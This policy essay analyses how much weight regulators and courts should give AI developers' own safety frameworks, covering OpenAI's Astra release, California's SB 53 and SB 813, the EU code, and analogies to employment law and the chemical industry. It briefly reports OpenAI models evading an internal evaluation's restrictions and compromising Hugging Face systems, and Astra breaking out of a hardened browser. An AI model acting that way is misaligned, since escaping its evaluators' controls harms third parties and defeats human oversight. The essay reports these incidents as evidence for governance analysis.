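# When regulators should defer to AI developers' safety frameworks, and how to test them for pretext

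## Safety frameworks, deference and pretext

A safety framework is a document in which an AI developer states how it will assess its most capable models for severe risks and how it will limit those risks. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, issued the first in September 2023. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to publish frameworks, and four more joined them later. Twelve companies had published one by December 2025, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a comparison by METR, the research organisation that first proposed such frameworks. Developers began writing them voluntarily, but California law now requires the largest developers to do so.

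A developer knows its own model better than anyone outside the company, which is a reason for regulators to rely on its judgment. But the developer also makes money from the model, so a measure it describes as a precaution may protect the public, the company's sales, or both. Regulators often cannot tell which from the framework's wording.

### What a framework contains

METR found nine parts that recur across the twelve frameworks. The "weights" in the table are the numbers a model learns in training, so anyone who copies them has the model.

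| Part | What the developer sets out | Frameworks with it (of 12) |
|---|---|---|
| Capability thresholds | The level of ability at which a model needs new protections | 9 |
| Security of model weights | How it will prevent theft of the model | 11 |
| Deployment safeguards | Refusals, monitoring, limits on who gets access | 12 |
| Conditions for halting deployment | When it will not release a model | 9 |
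| Conditions for halting development | When it will stop building a model | 8 |
| Full elicitation | How its tests will bring out everything a model can do | 7 |
| Timing of evaluations | When and how often it will test | 9 |
| Accountability | Who oversees the process, inside and outside | 12 |
| Updates | How it will revise the document | 12 |

These counts record whether a framework includes each part, even if that part is weak. They also go out of date quickly. In February 2026, Anthropic rewrote its policy, keeping its existing protections but dropping its promise to pause if it could not put the required protections in place, as the research institute GovAI explains in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. Anthropic also added regular risk reports, and in April it gave its Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body, the power to request outside review of them.

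OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two levels of dangerous capability, High and Critical. In cybersecurity, for example, a model is Critical if it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws ("zero-days") of every severity in many well-defended real-world systems without human help. It is also Critical if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a hardened target, given only a general goal.

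OpenAI runs automated tests with pass marks set beforehand and reports the results to its Safety Advisory Group, which is made up of company leaders. The group can ask for deeper testing by human experts before it makes a recommendation. OpenAI's chief executive or a delegate then decides, and a board committee oversees the decision. A model rated High needs sufficient safeguards before release. If a model is rated Critical, OpenAI must halt development until it has specified safeguards and security standards for that level.

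On August 7, 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out the Critical level for Astra, a model then still in development, and that it was pausing internal work on Astra that did not meet tighter security rules. In further testing, Astra scored 100% on a benchmark of writing attacks for known flaws. Because those flaws might have been in its training data, OpenAI built a second test from 20 recently disclosed flaws, during which Astra found and used two that were not yet known. In trials led by human experts, it broke out of a hardened browser and ran commands on the host computer. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), dated September 1, both designated the model Critical and declared its safeguards sufficient for release. One piece of evidence was that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in tests that tried to trick it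 into giving forbidden cyber assistance, compared with 59% for its predecessor. OpenAI released Astra two days later (*Safety overview*, 2026).

OpenAI wrote the definition, chose the pass marks, decided the result and judged its own safeguards good enough, although it had said that government agencies and outside organisations would also test the model.

### Deference, pretext and mixed motive

Deference means giving weight, in varying degrees, to another party's judgment because of who made it and how, without deciding the question afresh. A regulator defers to OpenAI if it accepts the verdict of September 1 because OpenAI reached it by a documented process, and does not repeat the tests. A regulator that reruns the browser trials and reaches the same conclusion is agreeing with OpenAI, not deferring to it.

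A pretext is a stated reason that is not the real or main reason for an action. If a company withdraws a feature "for safety" in order to keep a competitor from using it, the safety reason is a pretext. A company has mixed motives when a sincere safety reason and a commercial reason both support the same action. This is probably normal for companies that sell the systems they are trying to make safe.

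Safety and business motives are hard to distinguish in one clause of OpenAI's framework. If another developer releases a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may lower its own. It must first rigorously confirm the facts and judge that the change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the change and remain more protective than the other developer. The clause has a reasonable safety rationale, since one company's safeguards achieve less once the same capability is available elsewhere. It also has a business rationale, since companies don't want to bear costs that a rival avoids. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) also has an appendix on commitments related to competitors.

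People disagree publicly about why Anthropic rewrote its policy. Anthropic argues, in GovAI's summary, that some promises make sense only if other developers match them, because a careful company that falls behind can do less for safety. The person who led the rewrite went further in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, describing some of the old requirements as distorting the company's safety work. According to the newsletter writer thezvi in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, many outsiders now expect some effort from Anthropic but nothing that would much interfere with its business plans. The revised text fits both accounts, so choosing between them would require other evidence, such as what the company said internally or what it does when keeping a promise would hurt its business.

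### Adequate, followed, sincere

Much of the confusion about safety frameworks comes from treating three questions as one: whether the framework is good enough, whether the developer does what it promised, and whether the developer made those promises sincerely. A framework can fail on any one of these and pass on the other two.

A developer can sincerely follow a safety framework that is inadequate. Under xAI's framework, as METR quotes it, one criterion for releasing a model is a dishonesty rate of less than one in two on a test called MASK. xAI could believe in that figure and meet it every time, and the public would still get a model that may be dishonest in nearly half the test cases. In a milder example, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) conceded that the company needed a broader approach than its current framework. That did not require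 a broken promise or bad faith, because the models had advanced beyond what the framework covered. A framework can also be too vague. The critique *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* called the direction of OpenAI's misuse safeguards fine but found it very unclear what level of assurance would suffice, which also makes it hard for an inspector to find a breach.

A company can break a sound rule that it sincerely means to follow, for ordinary reasons. Anthropic's policy as it stood in 2025 called for a full assessment of a model once six months' worth of improvements in fine-tuning and similar techniques had accumulated. A testing team might agree with that rule and still miss the deadline by a month because a product launch had taken up its staff. Real cases tend to depend on wording. In April 2025 OpenAI wrote that it "expected" to update its framework before any model reached the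 Critical level. On August 18, 2026, when Astra may already have reached that level, OpenAI still described the update as something it would do. Whether OpenAI broke a commitment depends on whether stating an expectation counts as making one.

Sincerity is easier to illustrate with a hypothetical case. A company restricts its strongest hacking tools to vetted testers. The danger is real, the vetting rules are sensible, and staff follow them exactly. But the company adopted the scheme because its own security product was losing customers to firms that had built on its model. A regulator who checked only the framework's text and the company's conduct would find nothing wrong.

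A company's motive for restricting access affects what it does later, even if the immediate danger seems to justify the restriction whatever the motive. A company that restricts access to help sales will keep the restriction after the danger has passed, and will drop it while the danger lasts if that would help sales. Deference also depends more on the company's honest judgment than inspection does, because it covers the points that the regulator does not check.

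### Three ways a framework can serve a commercial aim

Weak promises can keep binding rules away. Yew and Judge (2025) develop this suspicion in *Anti-Regulatory AI*. They build on the legal scholar Tim Wu, who in 2003 described how the makers of file-sharing software used code to reduce the burden of copyright law. A company can avoid a law, by making breaches harder to detect or arranging its conduct so that the law does not apply, or it can change the law to make it less strict. Wu treated such changes as mainly the work of lobbyists, but Yew and Judge argue that technical measures can also bring them about.

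Their example of avoidance is a 2018 deal in which Google and Mastercard used encrypted records to match online advertising with purchases in shops. Companies can argue that encrypted records are no longer personal data and so fall outside privacy law. Safety frameworks belong in the category of change. Developers promise to apply certain safeguards if a test reveals a dangerous capability, and the promise carries weight because the tests look scientific. When legislators propose binding rules, the developers point out that the science is young. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote of a California bill in 2024 that this was "a reason not to legislate too prescriptively, too early". More research follows, some of it funded by the industry, and it adds authority to both the tests and the case for relying on voluntary promises.

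The account is plausible, but it is evidence about what the measures do, not what their makers intend. Yew and Judge do not claim that the measures fail to protect anyone or that their makers are insincere. They distinguish pretext, which depends on intention, from "washing", which exaggerates a good effect or hides a bad one, and from framing, which selects what to emphasise and may be entirely true. Most of what they document is framing. The immaturity of the science could also be a good reason to draft laws cautiously. California legislated anyway, using the framework as its instrument. If the voluntary promises were meant to prevent all binding rules, they failed there, though they may well have shaped the rules that followed.

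The opposite worry is that a framework restricts too much, and that the restrictions fall on people other than the developer. OpenAI warned that Astra's extra checks could slow or stop legitimate work, including defensive security. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported that when an action is flagged, the task stops for customers who reach the model through OpenAI's programming interface, and they cannot review the action and continue. Safety measures can also affect rivals. xAI's framework includes security measures against distillation, the practice of training a cheaper model on a better model's output. The stated aim is to prevent advanced capabilities from spreading without authorisation. Distillation also lets a competitor copy an expensive product for a fraction of the price, so measures against it protect xAI's investment, whether or not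 xAI intended that.

A law that requires what large developers already do may also impose costs that small developers can't afford. OpenAI estimates that its new monitoring uses roughly 20% of the computing power needed to run the monitored models. A company of its size can absorb that expense, but it might keep a newcomer out of the market.

Requirements to secure model weights would affect some developers even more, because they publish their weights so that anyone can run and modify the model. METR notes that deployment safeguards work only while the developer keeps the weights secure. But a law that demanded strict weight security above some level of capability would ban open-weight models above that level, even if its drafters didn't intend to. Frameworks can allow open release, as Google DeepMind's does where the benefits outweigh the risks. Still, developers that keep their weights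 closed have an incentive to favour strict requirements. Anthropic's rewritten policy turned some protections, including the demanding RAND Security Level 4 standard, into recommendations for the whole industry. A suspicious reader will see a company asking everyone to do what it no longer promises to do alone. In Anthropic's defence, an industry-wide rule would bind it as well.

### The conflict-of-interest debate of 2026

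These suspicions became a public argument in 2026, when American developers called for slower frontier development and warned about powerful Chinese open-weight models, which were undercutting them on price. Tom's Hardware's *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem* cites a Mozilla estimate from September that put open-weight models just over four months behind the leading closed American ones. Kristy Loke, who studies AI governance at King's College London, called the timing "very suspicious". Max von Thun, director of Open Markets Institute Europe, warned against letting the companies form "a safety cartel".

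Von Thun and Loke both accuse the companies of mixed motives, not of making the danger up, and that calls for a different response from a charge of fraud. Von Thun believes that many of the industry's safety views are "very genuinely held", but adds that the companies have weak defences against cheaper competitors. Loke sees both safety concerns and commercial anxiety.

A company can profit from warning about a real risk, as locksmiths do when they warn about burglars. In July, OpenAI's models evaded the restrictions of an internal evaluation and compromised systems at Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. The incident shows that the danger is real, but it also undercuts any suggestion that closed American models are the safe ones. The companies have some support from outside the industry for their position on open weights. Catherine Flick, a professor of ethics at the University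 of Staffordshire, thinks the harm from publicly available models with their refusals removed outweighs the research benefit.

A developer's willingness to delay its own products is also some evidence of sincerity, since a company that used safety purely as cover would have little reason to do so. OpenAI paused part of its training for two weeks after the break-in, and *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) confirms that the company has held back a successor, GPT-6.1 Astra. This evidence is limited because the account of the costs is OpenAI's own, and caution after a public embarrassment also protects a company's reputation. The same company can pause its training out of real alarm and, in the same month, support a rule mainly because it would hurt a competitor. A regulator looking for pretext therefore has to ask about a particular measure, because whether a company is sincere overall is too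 broad a question to answer.

### Why regulators defer, and what mistakes cost

Regulators are tempted to defer because few agencies have staff who could build a new test of browser exploits or interpret its results. They also have little time to get outside help. OpenAI went from "cannot rule out" to release in 27 days, and many agencies need longer than that to hire a consultant. Before release, the developer also controls who can examine the model. Under OpenAI's framework, third parties test a model's capabilities when the company deems it warranted and when testing is "available and feasible", and the company may redact what it publishes about the results.

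The consequences of a regulator's mistake depend on what the developer is using its framework to justify. If the developer is using it to justify a release or lighter regulation, a regulator who trusts a bad framework exposes the public to the harms it was supposed to prevent. OpenAI defines "severe harm" as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Distrusting a good framework, on the other hand, delays useful products, including tools that defenders need to find flaws before attackers do.

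When a developer restricts access, the consequences of misplaced trust and distrust are reversed. If a regulator wrongly trusts the developer, the developer gains power over its market, and customers and competitors lose access and face higher prices. Wrongly distrusting the developer removes a needed safeguard, and that error can be impossible to reverse because nobody can recall published weights or a working attack. A competition authority can usually still act against an unjustified restriction a year later, though a small company that depended on access may not survive that long.

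## Establishing what weight the law gives a framework

Before deciding how far to trust a framework, a regulator has to find out how much discretion the law gives it. A statute may let a developer offer its framework as one piece of evidence among many, or it may require the regulator to treat the developer as compliant once certain conditions are met. In the second case, the regulator's opinion of the framework or of the developer's motives hardly matters.

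### From evidence to safe harbour

Lawmakers can give a framework, a certificate or an audit five kinds of weight. The table runs from the weakest to the strongest.

| Form | What the developer gains | What the regulator still decides |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence | The document goes into the file with everything else | What it proves, if anything |
| Persuasive weight | The developer's judgment counts as far as it is thorough, well reasoned and consistent | Whether to agree with it |
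| Rebuttable presumption | The regulator treats a fact, such as due care, as proved until someone produces enough evidence against it | Whether the contrary evidence is enough |
| Deemed compliance | Meeting a substitute standard satisfies a legal duty | Whether the developer met the substitute |
| Safe harbour | The developer escapes liability, even for harm, if it meets stated conditions | Whether the developer met the conditions |

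A framework serves as evidence when a regulator uses it to show, for example, that a developer knew of a danger. It has persuasive weight when the regulator also gives some weight to the developer's conclusion that the danger is under control, much as American courts sometimes give weight to an agency's reading of a statute.

A presumption helps an AI developer more than it helps most manufacturers, because rebutting it requires test results and internal messages that the developer holds. Under deemed compliance, the regulator can no longer argue that the substitute standard is too low.

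All five forms help the developer. A legislature can also make a framework's promises enforceable against the company that wrote it, which is mainly what California has done.

### California's duty to obey one's own framework

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect in January 2026. The law, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines a large frontier developer as a company that has trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations and that, with its affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous year.

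The Act deals with "catastrophic risk", which it defines as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping the control of its developer or user. The definition does not cover harm to competitors and customers from an unnecessary restriction.

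Under Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12*, each large developer must "write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework that describes how it approaches ten matters:

1. building national standards, international standards and industry best practice into the framework;
2. setting thresholds for dangerous capabilities and testing models against them;
3. applying safeguards in light of the test results;
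4. reviewing the tests and safeguards before it releases a model or uses it extensively inside the company;
5. using third parties to assess the risks and the safeguards;
6. updating the framework, and deciding when a modified model needs new disclosures;
7. securing unreleased model weights;
8. identifying and responding to critical safety incidents;
9. governing itself internally so that all this happens;
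10. managing the risks of its own internal use, including a model that gets around oversight.

The Act requires the developer to describe its approach. It sets no capability threshold, minimum safeguard or required number of outside testers, and no state agency has to approve the framework. If a company writes that it will bring in outside testers when it sees a need, it has arguably described its approach to matter five.

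The developer must review its framework at least once a year. If it makes a "material modification", it has 30 days to publish the new version and a justification, so it can change the framework before explaining why. The Act does not define "material" or require the justification to be sound, though the ban on misleading statements applies to anything the justification says about catastrophic risk.

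When it releases a new model, a large developer must also summarise its risk assessments, their results, the extent to which outside evaluators took part and what else it did to follow the framework. An investigator can compare these summaries with the developer's promises. The developer may redact trade secrets and security-sensitive details, but it must describe and justify each redaction as far as it can without revealing them, and keep the unredacted text for five years.

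No frontier developer may make a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk from its models or about how it manages that risk. A large developer also may not mislead the public about whether it follows its framework. A statement is exempt only if it was made in good faith and was reasonable under the circumstances, so the exemption doesn't cover an honest but careless claim or a plausible claim that the company knew to be false.

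California's attorney general could try to use this ban against a pretext. If a company announced that it had withdrawn a feature to manage catastrophic risk, but internal messages showed that nobody thought the feature was dangerous, the announcement would be a false statement about how the company manages that risk. The case would be much harder if the feature was somewhat dangerous and the company merely left out that the withdrawal also hurt a competitor, because the announcement would be true.

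Only the attorney general can sue for penalties, which depend on severity and cannot exceed $1 million per violation. For a company just over the revenue threshold, the maximum penalty for one violation is 0.2% of annual revenue.

Following its framework gives a developer little legal protection. Doing so lets it rebut a claim that it broke the framework, but under the Act's text in AGORA, the Act's duties add to those under other laws and do not replace them. Someone injured by a model can still sue for negligence, and the developer can offer its framework only as evidence.

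SB 53 does contain stronger forms of weight, but for narrower purposes. The state's Office of Emergency Services, which receives incident reports, may designate a federal reporting rule as equivalent to California's. A developer that opts into the federal rule is then deemed compliant with the state's incident-reporting duties, but only to the extent that it meets the federal standard, and failing to meet that standard breaks California law. The Act also shifts the burden of proof in whistleblower cases. Once an employee shows that reporting a danger contributed to a dismissal, the developer must show by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed the employee anyway for legitimate, independent reasons. This tests for mixed motives, but only in how a company treats its staff, not in why it adopts a safety measure.

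### How the duty can reward vague promises

Suppose one developer promises to finish its cyber tests at least 14 days before every release, and another promises to run them "at appropriate points". Both rush a launch. The first finishes its tests ten days before release, so it has broken its framework and faces a penalty. The second finishes the night before and has probably broken nothing. When the first developer next revises its framework, its lawyers will have a good reason to recommend the second developer's wording.

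Under SB 53, a company that makes precise promises takes on legal risk that its competitors can avoid. This happens because the law enforces a text that the regulated company wrote. An ordinary safety rule holds every company to the same standard, and a company can't loosen it by choosing weaker wording. Critics who accused OpenAI of breaking its framework with GPT-5.3-Codex ended up arguing with the company over how to read an ambiguous clause.

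Exceptions written into a framework work in a similar way. If OpenAI lowered its safeguards under its clause on less careful competitors, and met that clause's conditions, it would still be complying with its framework and therefore with this part of the Act.

Developers also have some reasons to write precise frameworks. A developer must cover all ten matters, and the attorney general could argue that a framework of empty phrases is not a "compliant document". Outsiders can compare frameworks and embarrass the developers with the vaguest ones. A precise framework is also more useful in court, since a developer accused of negligence can point to a specific test that it promised and carried out. But that helps only if someone sues, while the developer risks breaking a precise promise with every release. Regulators who have discretion can reduce this imbalance by giving more weight to promises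 that an outsider could check.

The legislature seems to have known that it was not certifying anyone's safety. In its findings, it stated an intent "to create more transparency" and said that collective safety will depend partly on developers taking care in proportion to the foreseeable risks.

### From immunity to evidence in SB 813

California's legislators then had to decide whether a developer should get more legal credit for an outside check than for its own framework. They changed their minds several times over SB 813, a bill by Senator Jerry McNerney.

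The March 2025 version of the bill would have had California's attorney general designate private bodies, called "multistakeholder regulatory organizations", to certify AI models and applications. Certification would have given a complete defence against claims for injury or property damage, except where the misconduct was intentional. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *Multistakeholder regulatory organizations* (2025) called this "near total immunity". It also noted that the bill's sponsor, Fathom, hoped to become one of the certifying bodies.

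The committee's main objection was that the bill would create bad incentives. A company that buys a certified product and is liable only for intentional harm has a reason not to look for defects, because knowing about them could later make the harm look intentional. Certifiers that compete for clients have a reason to lower their standards. Supporters, including a group of academics and civil society experts, answered that traditional agencies cannot keep up with the technology but independent specialists could. The consumer lawyers who opposed the bill didn't dispute the value of good private standards, but argued that courts could already consider such standards without a special defence.

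McNerney agreed to replace the defence with a rebuttable presumption that the developer of a certified product had taken due care. A plaintiff could overcome the presumption with admissible evidence that the court found contrary to it. That version stalled on May 23, 2025, when the Senate's appropriations committee held the bill (Plural Policy, 2025). By June 2026, the bill proposed a state commission that would write two levels of audit standard, one for minimum compliance and one for best practice, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *California Artificial Intelligence Standards and Safety Commission* (2026).

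The final version of SB 813 became law on September 9, 2026, without the commission. According to the text in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), an audit under a standard identified through the law is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" a lawsuit over harm.

A hypothetical case shows how much changed. A delivery van running on certified driving software kills a pedestrian at dusk. The family sues the software's developer for negligence and has an email in which an engineer warned, a month before the crash, that the system often missed people in low light. The developer had not fixed the problem.

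Under the bill of March 2025, the developer wins by producing the certificate. The email shows carelessness, perhaps serious, but no intent to hurt anyone. The committee's analysis used a similar death to make this point, and noted that the company running the vehicles would also escape liability.

Under the amended bill, the court starts by presuming that the developer took due care. The email is evidence to the contrary, so the presumption probably falls away and the family has to prove negligence in the usual way, as it would if there were no certificate. The presumption matters more if the family never finds the email. The family might then ask the jury to infer carelessness from the accident itself, and the certificate could defeat that inference.

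Under the enacted law, if the software had passed a qualifying audit, the audit would be one piece of evidence alongside the email. The developer would argue that getting audited shows it was careful. The family would reply that the auditor examined an earlier version, never tested it at dusk and was paid by the developer. The law allows that payment as long as it does not depend on the result. The jury could believe either side, and the audit would create no presumption in favor of either.

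The law does not require anyone to undergo an audit. California's Government Operations Agency has until January 1, 2028 to set criteria for the designated auditors, which the law now calls "independent verification organizations". Developers may therefore have few qualifying audits to offer before then. According to CIO Dive, a companion law, AB 1405, creates a state registry of AI auditors with standards for independence, transparency and integrity. Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum, a policy group, told MLex (2026) that she expected 2027 to be "the year of the AI audit".

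The clause on audits concerns lawsuits over harm and does not govern how the attorney general enforces SB 53, but it still helps show how much weight California gives outside checks. A developer has little basis for claiming that its own unaudited framework should be conclusive when an independent audit is not.

### The European code and OpenAI's request to California

In the European Union, a developer has the same legal duties whether its framework is strong, weak or missing. Article 55 of the AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence, requires providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", roughly the most capable ones, to evaluate their models, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and secure the models against attack.

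Independent experts drafted a Code of Practice that fills in the details, and the Commission published it in July 2025. Signing is voluntary. Companies that accept its safety chapter agree to write a safety framework, keep it up to date and report to the Commission's AI Office on each model. The AI Act allows developers to rely on the code to demonstrate compliance until the EU publishes a harmonised technical standard. A developer that met that standard would be presumed to comply with the duties the standard covers. Following the code carries less weight, and the code states that adherence is not conclusive evidence of compliance. Developers that neither sign the code nor follow a standard must show the Commission another adequate way of meeting their duties.

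Since August 2, 2026, the Commission has been able to enforce these rules. It can demand documents, evaluate a model itself, order a developer to reduce a risk or withdraw a model, and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. When it sets a fine, it must take into account the developer's commitments under the code. A signatory therefore gets credit for its commitments, but the Commission can still find that they were not enough.

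OpenAI wanted California to give the code far more weight. On August 11, 2025, seven weeks before SB 53 became law, Lehane (2025), the company's chief global affairs officer, sent Governor Gavin Newsom a letter titled *Recognition of International and Federal AI Safety Frameworks for State Law Compliance*. He asked the state to consider developers compliant "when they sign onto a parallel regulatory framework" such as the EU code, or when they have a safety agreement with a relevant federal agency. OpenAI had just announced that it intended to sign the code and was already working with the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a federal body that tests models for national security risks.

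Some of the letter's reasons are good. A company that has to prove the same thing to three governments spends time on paperwork that it could spend on safety. Lehane also argued that federal testers have sensitive information and national security expertise that a state cannot match. He asked California to exempt smaller developers from rules that larger companies can more easily handle, which doesn't look like an attempt to keep newcomers out.

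The exemption would have taken effect when a developer signed the code, so a developer could have signed it, failed to follow it, and still asked California to treat the developer as compliant. Even a developer that followed the code would have had a stronger legal position in California than in the EU, where adherence does not conclusively prove compliance. SB 53's clause on federal incident reporting avoids both problems because it protects a developer only to the extent that the developer meets the substitute standard, and it makes failure to meet that standard a violation of state law. A regulator that receives a similar request can ask for the same two conditions.

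### Audits and minimum requirements

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, resembles California's SB 53. It requires large developers to publish a framework and to report safety incidents within 72 hours, whereas California generally allows 15 days. The Illinois legislature went further in 2026 by passing SB 315, which requires independent third-party audits. IAPP's *A View from DC* calls this requirement the main difference between the Illinois bill and the other two states' laws.

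An auditor inside the company can find out whether the tests took place, which an outsider reading a summary cannot. But if the framework only promises to test "at appropriate points", the auditor will probably report that the company kept its promise. To deal with vague promises like this, a law also has to prescribe some of the framework's content.

The leading federal bill tries to do both. In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, circulated a draft that combined published frameworks with a form of third-party audit and whistleblower protection, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026). On July 23, they introduced a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026) explains that large developers would have to comply with their own frameworks, as in California,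 but the frameworks would also have to meet minimum requirements. An independent auditor would check compliance every year.

Congress has not passed the bill. LegiScan's *US HB9925* listed it in September as pending before the House Energy and Commerce Committee. It will lapse when the current Congress ends in January 2027 unless both chambers pass it first. On December 2, Keith (2026) reported in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* that there was still no comprehensive federal law.

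Even so, the bill matters to state regulators because it could displace the laws they enforce. As introduced, it would have stopped states from adding "new substantive obligations" on how AI developers disclose risks, undergo outside audits and report incidents. On November 19, Trahan released an outline that would instead preserve state laws that protect the public more than the federal law does, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). Obernolte has not agreed to her changes, and Trahan may go ahead without him, according to Politico reporting cited in Lau, Frame and colleagues' *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026).

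Democrats will control both chambers of Congress from January, but they will face a president who has repeatedly rejected sweeping AI legislation. In December 2025 he ordered a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws. An executive order cannot repeal a state statute, so SB 53 stands unless a court strikes it down or Congress overrides it. SB 53's own terms say it does not apply where federal law preempts it.

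### The White House accord and the law of deception

A promise can acquire legal weight even if no AI statute mentions it. On September 29, 2026, President Trump and the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI and Nvidia, with OpenAI's president, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary commitment. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* sets out the four layers of control that the companies accepted:

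- internal controls that monitor what a model can do and whether it behaves as intended;
- an internal team that checks those controls;
- an independent external auditor or evaluator;
- an independent committee of the board that receives the reports and makes sure that someone fixes the problems.

The accord has no formal enforcement mechanism (Baker Botts, *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy*, 2026), although Trump called it "morally binding". It also creates no presumption or safe harbour for companies that keep their commitments.

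The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) might be able to enforce a framework even if no law required the developer to adopt it. Section 5 of the FTC Act prohibits unfair or deceptive acts or practices. Under the agency's long-standing definition, a practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to their decisions. The FTC has used this rule for decades against companies that broke their own privacy policies, although no law had required them to make those particular promises. The Cato Institute, a libertarian research organisation, says public commitments could expose AI companies to the same kind of enforcement.

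The accord's wording helps the FTC because it makes it harder to argue that customers were never meant to rely on the companies' promise. According to the text in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026), the companies "are committed to doing this" whether or not any law requires it, and they present safe development as a way to build trust with customers and the public.

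The strength of a case would depend on which promise the company broke. If a signatory told customers that an independent auditor had checked its controls when it had never hired one, the FTC would have a straightforward claim. If the company had controls but the dispute was over whether they were "robust", the agency would first have to persuade a court that the word has a definite meaning. It would also have to show that the promise was likely to affect what people bought or used, which is more plausible for a bank choosing a coding agent than for someone using a free chatbot.

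The Cato Institute's analysis lists questions the accord leaves unanswered, including who decides whether controls are robust and whether a favourable audit means the government will not sue. Until the second question is answered, a company can safely treat a favourable audit only as evidence. Cato worries that this uncertainty gives the executive wide room to punish companies with little justification. It also gives a sympathetic administration room to ignore broken promises.

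FTC Chairman Andrew Ferguson has opened an investigation into several AI companies for possible unfair or deceptive practices, Baker Botts reports. He has also warned against letting companies use safety concerns to lobby for rules that would protect them from competition. The FTC may therefore have to deal with both companies that do less for safety than they promised and companies that use safety to keep competitors out. It does not need to prove a motive when a company does less than it promised, because a company can deceive consumers under Section 5 without intending to. A developer that sincerely and reasonably believed its controls were working could rely on the good-faith exception in California's SB 53 and still lose to the FTC.

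## What happened when regulators and courts relied on firms' own systems

There is little evidence yet on how well it works to rely on AI developers' frameworks, because the laws requiring those frameworks are so new. But courts and regulators in other fields have relied on companies' own systems for decades, and researchers have measured some of the results.

### Judges and anti-discrimination procedures

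The US Civil Rights Act of 1964 banned employment discrimination but said little about how employers had to prevent it. Employers filled the gap with complaint procedures, formal evaluations and anti-harassment policies. Such measures may protect employees, or they may be what sociologists call symbolic compliance, in which an organisation appears to follow a rule but carries on much as before.

In *When organizations rule*, Edelman, Krieger and colleagues (2011) studied how judges treated these procedures in a random sample of 1,024 federal discrimination opinions from 1965 to 1999. Over time, judges increasingly inferred that an employer had treated people fairly just because it had a procedure. They were most likely to do so when the employee lacked clout and when they had to rule on something nobody could observe directly, such as bias.

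Suppose a warehouse worker says her manager passed her over for promotion because she is a woman, and the employer points to its complaint procedure. A careful judge would ask whether anyone had ever won a complaint and whether the person deciding complaints reported to the same manager, but a judge who defers in the way the study describes would not.

Edelman and colleagues call the wider process "legal endogeneity". Employers devise a structure, lawyers come to regard it as compliance, and eventually judges do too. Safety frameworks have a similar history. Developers wrote them first, and California then built its law around them.

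We can't tell from the study how often the judges were wrong, because an opinion doesn't reveal whether the employer really discriminated. Some employers with good procedures surely treated their staff well. Cases that settled before a ruling left no opinion to study. *When “Best Practices” Win, Employees Lose*, a later article by Krieger, Best and Edelman (2015), reports that employers were much more likely to win when judges relied on procedures uncritically. It used the same set of opinions, so it isn't independent confirmation. The cause could also run the other way, if judges who had already decided for the employer cited its procedures as a convenient reason.

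### The chemical industry's Responsible Care programme

In 1984 a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people and damaged the reputation of the whole chemical industry. The main American trade association responded in 1989 with Responsible Care, a set of codes that every member had to adopt.

King and Lenox (2000) report in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* that the codes contained over 100 management practices but left each company to set its own targets. The pollution code required "ongoing reduction of wastes and releases" without specifying an amount. A company could have satisfied it with a programme to use less paper in its offices. Companies assessed their own progress every year, and the results did not need outside verification. One board member described the association's approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association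 could expel a member that persistently ignored the codes, but it had never done so.

King and Lenox tested whether the programme's members cut pollution faster than other chemical companies. They used emissions reports that 3,606 plants, owned by about 1,500 companies, filed with the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) between 1987 and 1996. Only 130 companies belonged to the programme in 1990 and 160 in 1996, but they were large and owned about a third of the plants.

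The researchers weighted each chemical by its toxicity, because total tonnage would have been misleading. A pound of arsenic counted 5,000 times as much as a pound of isopropyl alcohol. They then estimated each plant's expected pollution from its size, its branch of the industry and the year. A company's score was the average difference between its plants' actual and expected emissions, with larger plants counting for more. The researchers tracked how that score changed from year to year.

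Companies that polluted more than expected were more likely to be members, and members' scores improved more slowly than other companies' scores. The slower improvement was no longer statistically significant when King and Lenox controlled for fixed differences between companies, largely because that method relies only on companies that joined or left during the study. Members may also have reported their emissions more fully than others did, which would have made them look dirtier than they were. The study measured emissions, not accidents or injuries to workers. It gives good reason to doubt that membership helped, but only weak evidence that it did harm.

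Emissions across the industry fell by nearly half over the period. After 1990, non-members improved faster than before, while members continued to improve at their earlier pace. King and Lenox suggest that the programme may have drawn public attention to the companies outside it.

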